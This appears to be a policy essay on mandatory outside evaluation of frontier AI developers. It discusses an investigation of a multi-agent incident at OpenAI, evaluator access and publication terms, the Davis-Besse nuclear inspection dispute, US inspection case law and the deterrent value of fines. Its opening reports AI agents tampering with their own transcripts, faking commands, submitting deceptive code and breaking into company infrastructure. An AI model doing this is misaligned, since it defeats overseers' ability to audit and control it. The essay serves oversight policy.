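The investigators read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they questioned in their first report how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted gaps in their second. They estimate that they eventually received just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With only the original two days,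 they would have had much less complete data.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. It also left out the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure.

Leaving out that week weakened the evidence from the dates in scope. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes and no sign that agents had edited logs afterwards, but they could not rule it out. The later break-in might have given agents new ways to edit the logs.

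The investigators relied solely on OpenAI's word for some facts. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

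They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced some of their decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing so much during a busy period.

The investigators also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have its GPT-5.6 Sol model read the transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was therefore the subject of the inquiry, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could probably have paid for the computing. Replacing the tool would have been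 harder, because OpenAI was unlikely to let a rival's model read its transcripts.

The tool was a bigger problem than the money. One AI agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators caught these errors but expect there were others. They found no case of the model lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed.

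The investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about why they did it. The day before the first visit, METR had published a proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outsiders to examine whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain a lot, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

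### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

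Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. Accenture's Faculty, its largest and best-funded partner, is new to this role, so it may have less freedom to publish than METR.

OpenAI replied that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This is a real but limited concession. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact anything non-public comes close to a veto.

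OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but without a time limit a developer could delay an embarrassing report until after a launch or a share sale.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing company secrets (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question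 the company's commitment to safety*).

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. It also said there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but gave no details.

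Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published enough evidence. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed has good reason to avoid them all. At the Upper Big Branch mine, fear of losing their jobs kept miners from complaining. The September letter from AI researchers on evaluators' minimum conditions also called for protection from retaliation.

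### What the two companies have agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table shows Anthropic's tiers and the two OpenAI agreements with the clearest terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
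| Anthropic, second tier (no evaluator named) | More information than the first tier | No approval; evaluators can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
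| OpenAI and METR | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But those examiners, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, are there by law, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

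News reports differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Reuters reports that all three are off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, describes them only as grounds for redaction. METR can still consider the architecture in its conclusions if it is only barred from publishing it, but if it cannot see the architecture at all, it may miss a risk that depends on the design.

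The right to dispute redactions also has limits. After Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, readers knew that important evidence was missing but could not judge it for themselves.

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. A researcher told NPR that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

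*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

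The other two agreements have narrower aims. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected.

### Protecting trade secrets

The companies' worry about secrets is legitimate. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass on useful knowledge, and an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than a developer's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Some secrets, such as a way around a biological-weapons filter, are also dangerous in themselves.

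Developers can limit the risk of theft without limiting what evaluators learn. They can keep the model on their own machines and let evaluators work through a controlled connection, with temporary accounts and a log of every file they open. Charnock and colleagues note that such controls are routine in other industries. The controls take staff time to set up, and evaluators will still remember what they saw.

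Restrictions on evaluators' work at other companies address that problem, but in such a small field they can greatly reduce the number of evaluators available. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed barring people from working inside two companies at the same time, and OpenAI's agreements provide for "cool off periods". If a researcher spent 11 weeks at one company and then had to wait 13 weeks before entering another, they could complete about two assignments a year instead of four. A ban on working at two companies at once seems easier to justify than a long wait between assignments.

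Another measure under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators. This would be acceptable when evaluators work on the model itself but very damaging when they interview staff, because few people will criticize their employer in front of a colleague who reports back.

Redaction can protect secrets without preventing outside scrutiny if someone independent reads the original. METR worked from a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public has to trust METR's judgement of the missing passages. A regulator with the full text could also order the company to restore a passage that it had no good reason to remove.

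### The minimum terms of a mandate

A law that required outside evaluation would have to fix at least the following terms, because a developer could use any of them to narrow the scope:

- **Access.** Evaluators get at least AL2 for risks such as biological and cyber misuse. For agents inside the company, they also get the logs and monitoring records that the company's own risk staff use.
- **Time.** They have at least 20 business days for each risk, counted from the day their access works, and can return if the data turn out to be incomplete.
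- **Dates and questions.** They can extend the investigation to any event that may have caused the problem or damaged the evidence.
- **Staff.** They can speak privately to any employee, and the company may not punish anyone for answering their questions truthfully.
- **Tools.** A common fund pays for the computing, and evaluators can use at least one analysis tool that the developer did not make.
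- **Publication.** The developer has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct errors and fix weaknesses, but no right to approve the report. It can delay the details of an unfixed weakness, but not the finding that one exists.
- **Redaction.** The law lists the permitted grounds, and the report marks each removal and explains how it affects the conclusions. The regulator receives the full text and settles disputes.

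Legislators may have to give up some of these terms to pass a law. They could more safely compromise on time or depth of access than on private interviews, because evaluators can state in their report that they had only ten days or could not see the model's internal activity. Without private interviews, an employee may be too afraid to warn evaluators of a problem, and the report would then omit it.

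## Enforcing the scope when the operator objects

An operator may object that a required inspection is unnecessary, too costly or unlawful. The outcome depends on who has to prove their case and whether the operator can keep operating as before during the dispute. In the autumn of 2001, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio argued with the NRC over one inspection for about three months while the reactor kept running.

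### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

Dozens of tubes, called nozzles, pass through the steel lid of a reactor like Davis-Besse's. In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. Operators had to shut down a reactor to inspect its nozzles.

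By November, ten of the 12 reactors had been inspected or had agreed to the deadline, and the NRC gave one more reactor an extra 19 days because it had already been shut down for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. Its case rested largely on its own earlier inspections, but the photographs it submitted were too poor to prove much. It also cited the cost of a second shutdown, the region's winter electricity supply, the shortage of specialists and the extra radiation exposure for inspectors.

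The NRC's staff had strong indirect evidence against waiting. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. The staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. The agency's lawyers raised no legal objection, and the commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

The NRC's inspector general later investigated why the agency never issued the order. According to the December 2002 report, which Arora (2013) reproduces in *Davis-Besse*, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear president about the draft order on about 27 November and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon the company had sent a list, offering to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling.

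The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote they chose between the offer and the shutdown order, and three people wanted the order. The manager in charge then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the offer. It kept no record of the discussion or of who attended.

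After the shutdown, workers found the cracks that the NRC had expected. They also found an unexpected cavity beside one nozzle, where leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, notes that the thin lining left beneath the cavity was not designed to hold pressure, and that it was bulging slightly and had begun to crack.

### Who had to prove what

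The staff faced a different question in each vote. In choosing between the offer and the order, they could ask whether FirstEnergy had shown that waiting was safe. In the second vote, anyone still worried had to predict an accident within about 11 weeks. A careful engineer might well answer no to both questions. By asking the second one, the manager moved the burden of proof from the company to the staff who doubted it.

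The NRC had a similar legal difficulty. Its rules forbade any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, but officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking that rule. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because the NRC could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down and looking. The staff had based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition instead.

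The inspector general concluded that the NRC appeared to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard of absolute proof. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this on behalf of the commissioners in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He replied that the NRC did not need absolute proof to issue an order based on a hazard, and that it would have issued one if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. But the official who would have signed the order had told the inspector general that he never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered the official raising such doubts. Even if the commissioners were right about the law, the NRC was in a weak position if the official with the power to issue the order believed he couldn't.

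The NRC also estimated the risk of waiting:

1. It put the chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year.
2. It took from FirstEnergy an estimate that such a leak had a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the reactor core.
3. It multiplied the two, which gave an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year.
4. It converted this into about 1 in 200,000 for the seven weeks after 31 December. (Scaling by time alone gives a figure nearer 1 in 140,000.)

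The NRC would not normally approve a change to a plant that added a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 or more, and this estimate was over five times as high. It was also ten times the limit suggested in the agency's guidance for relaxing a plant's technical rules. NRC officials defended the decision by saying that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They also denied using this estimate, but GAO found nothing in the records to support them. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was even higher, mainly because the calculation left out corrosion.

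Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by a cavity nobody knew about. He has a point, since the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. But when the NRC agreed to wait, it weighed only the danger its staff wanted inspectors to look for, and not the chance that an inspection might also reveal a danger nobody had anticipated.

### How cost entered the decision

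The inspector general found that the delay was due in large part to a desire to save FirstEnergy money. Meserve said this was wrong, because the NRC considers an operator's costs only after it is satisfied about safety. GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC's records neither supported nor refuted the finding.

Cost appears to have mattered a good deal in setting the dates. NRC staff told the inspector general that they had chosen 31 December for practical reasons, to give operators five months to schedule the work. FirstEnergy said it could not begin refuelling before 16 February because its new fuel would not arrive sooner. That became the agreed date, the earliest on which the company could avoid a separate shutdown. The staff then considered whether they could tolerate that date rather than how soon the inspection ought to happen.

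The deadline was also hard to defend because it had been set for practical reasons. The commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December but unsafe a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. No regulator could answer that question about any deadline, because the risk builds up gradually. A law can avoid the problem by making the deadline binding unless the operator proves that a later date is as safe.

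The NRC got little in return for the extra weeks. One official described the company's measures as "window dressing", because lowering the temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff valued the operator who would stand ready to start emergency cooling, but learned only after approving the delay that this person would also have other duties. The NRC took a year to record its reasons, and Meserve conceded that it should have done so earlier and should have understood the measures in detail.

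### Limits in American law

An operator can also object that the inspection is illegal. Three American cases show what such an objection may turn on.

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the agency had selected the business for a routine inspection. Barlow refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to three. The majority objected that the workplace safety law let officials in the field decide when and whom to search, and wanted a neutral judge to check their choice.

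The warrant that the ruling requires is fairly easy to get. An inspector needs no evidence of a violation, only a general plan that selects businesses by neutral criteria. A judge can also grant the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced. But the warrant sets out the scope of the search, and the Supreme Court expected inspectors to stay within it. The Court also rejected the government's claim that inspectors could examine any record related to their visit without a warrant. Most of the evidence at an AI company is in logs and files, so a vaguely worded warrant could lead to a long dispute over what evaluators may open.

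*Barlow's* also left an exception for closely regulated businesses, such as dealers in liquor and firearms. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections on similar reasoning. The operator of a stone quarry had objected that quarries, unlike underground mines, had no long tradition of regulation. The majority replied that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and that judging by its age alone would produce absurd results. The mine safety statute specifies how often inspectors will come and what standards they will apply, which leaves officials much less discretion than the workplace law did. The Court also noted that commercial property has weaker protection against such searches than a private home.

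A court would probably start from *Barlow's* if a state sent inspectors into an AI company today, because nobody has yet regulated frontier models as closely as mines. *Donovan v. Dewey* suggests that the state would have a better argument for entering without a warrant if a statute set how often inspections happen, which risks they cover and which records evaluators may read. Such a statute would also stop the developer from narrowing the scope. A law that merely allowed officials to inspect "as necessary" would be weaker on both counts.

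In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled that the US Department of Agriculture could not enforce its salmonella standard for ground beef. Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, had repeatedly failed the department's salmonella tests. The department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant because a company cannot sell meat without federal inspection. The statute allowed the department to act against insanitary conditions in a plant, but a failed test did not show that the plant was insanitary, because salmonella could already be in the meat when it arrived.

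A developer could make the same argument. Suppose a law lets a regulator act against "inadequate safeguards", and the regulator fails Model X because it scores highly on a test of hacking ability. The developer could reply that the test measures the model's abilities, not the company's safeguards. A developer that had built its product on another company's model might also argue, like Supreme Beef, that the danger came from its supplier. Legislators can prevent both arguments by writing a statute that names the dangers regulators may test for and makes the developer responsible for the finished system, including parts from suppliers.

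### Powers and penalties in AI law

The European Commission has much stronger powers over frontier developers than any American state. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

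These powers have applied only since August 2026, so no contested case has had time to go through the courts. The procedure allows for a compromise like the one at Davis-Besse. Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could produce quick results, but officials would have to check the commitments in detail before accepting them, which the NRC failed to do with FirstEnergy's offer of an extra operator.

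California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 mainly adds a yearly audit from 2028, which should make it more likely that somebody notices when a developer breaks its own rules.

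Recommendations California published in November 2026 would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous. CalMatters reports that officials could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

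An emergency power is valuable but unlikely to enforce the scope of an inspection. It applies once a danger is visible, whereas most disputes over scope concern dangers that nobody has looked for yet. Officials may also hesitate to use a power with such large consequences. According to GAO, by 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating reactor to shut down only once in 28 years, after it discovered control room staff asleep on duty in 1987. One NRC engineer told the inspector general that an order would give an operator a "black eye" even if the operator fought it in court. If a regulator's only strong power would do that much damage, an operator can expect the regulator to negotiate. A regulator that also had milder powers, such as suspending one dangerous permission until a test is complete, would be more likely to use them.

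### When a fine deters

A developer that cares only about money gains from hiding a risk unless the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance that the developer is caught and fined, hiding the risk does not pay when

p × F > G

Dividing both sides by *F* gives the chance of detection that the regulator needs, which is anything above G/F.

Suppose the developer of Model X would gain $100 million by concealing a problem with its internal agents and releasing the model a few weeks earlier. The next table shows how likely detection must be to deter concealment at different fines, both for this gain and for a gain of $1 billion.

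| Fine if caught | Detection needed for a $100 million gain | Detection needed for a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, one later violation) | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $300 million | More than 33% | No chance is high enough |
| $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion turnover) | More than 8% | More than 83% |

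Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would cost the developer only a hundredth of what it gained. The attorney general would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the total fines to exceed the gain. The European fine is a strong deterrent for the smaller gain but a weak one for the larger, and a company that believes it is in a race could stand to gain a lot.

Better inspection can partly replace a larger fine. If Model X's agents hold dangerous permissions for 30 days of a quarter, one random visit has a 33 per cent chance of catching them, and the fine would need to be more than $300 million. Four random visits raise the chance to about 80 per cent, and the fine would need to be a little over $125 million.

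These figures are the most favourable because they assume that everyone who is caught pays the maximum fine. Suppose instead that evaluators have a 20 per cent chance of finding the problem, the regulator then has a 50 per cent chance of proving its case, and the fine is a quarter of the $1.2 billion maximum. The expected penalty is only $30 million (0.2 × 0.5 × $300 million), so hiding the problem is profitable again.

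The NRC had the same weakness in 2001. It could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day. Davis-Besse could generate 882 megawatts, so at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour it would have earned about $635,000 a day. The maximum daily fine for a single violation would have been less than a fifth of that.

Developers may also lose customers or be sued by victims or governments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, and damages from such a case could be much larger than any fine under SB 53. But these losses mostly follow harm that has already become public, so they do less to deter a company from hiding a risk that may never materialize.

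The calculation also assumes that the company knows about the risk. A developer that sincerely believes an inspection is pointless isn't hiding anything and won't expect a fine. Its managers would resist the inspection as firmly as dishonest ones would. A fine also can't do much about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### Withholding approval

A regulator can instead forbid a dangerous step until the operator has shown that it is safe. The longer the dispute lasts, the longer the operator must wait. Under a system of fines, the operator usually benefits from delay, because it can continue while the regulator gathers evidence.

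Davis-Besse shows the difference, because the NRC dealt with the same plant and company in both ways. Before the shutdown, the reactor was running and the staff struggled to justify stopping it. In 2001 the agency hardly knew that the plant's safety culture was a problem. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart, which took two years to get. The company made considerable repairs and had to examine its own management, since the NRC had concluded that the company put production ahead of safety. As late as February 2004, the agency doubted that the improvements would last. According to GAO, when the NRC approved the restart in March, it required an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

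The discovery of the cavity explains much of this change, since any regulator would have been stricter after such a scare. But the NRC also no longer had to prove that an accident was likely, so it could ask for more evidence and wait. The FAA gained a similar advantage when it stopped letting Boeing issue its own airworthiness certificates.

A serious drawback of withholding approval is that the regulator loses little by being too cautious. Everybody will blame it for approving a dangerous model, but hardly anybody outside the company may notice if it delays a safe one for six months. Useful products would arrive late, and developers in other countries might not wait. A law can limit the damage by giving the regulator a deadline, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal. It should also require approval only for a few steps that could cause great harm, such as letting agents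 change code on the company's servers. Fines are adequate for a late report or an incomplete record if they are large enough.

The law should also require much less evidence to order an inspection than to stop an operation. At Davis-Besse, inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor, which made the inspection very expensive and gave the NRC a reason to demand strong evidence before insisting on it. Evaluators can usually test a copy of an AI model while customers keep using the original. Reasonable suspicion, or the risk being on the official list, should therefore be enough to require a test.

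A refusal should itself count as a violation. The IAEA's board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium before declaring the country in breach of its agreement. An AI regulator that had to prove a danger existed before punishing a developer for refusing to test for it would face the same Catch-22 as the NRC.

Suppose the law requires an outside test before Model X's agents may change code on the company's servers, and the developer objects:

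- **The test is unnecessary.** The developer must show that an earlier outside test still applies. It cannot rely on the absence of known problems if nobody independent has looked for them.
- **The test is too costly.** The developer may propose a cheaper method, and the evaluator decides whether it would answer the same question. Cost can change how the evaluator tests, but it cannot remove the risk from the list.
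- **The test is unlawful.** The developer may go to court. Unless a judge orders otherwise, the agents do not get the permission while the case is pending.
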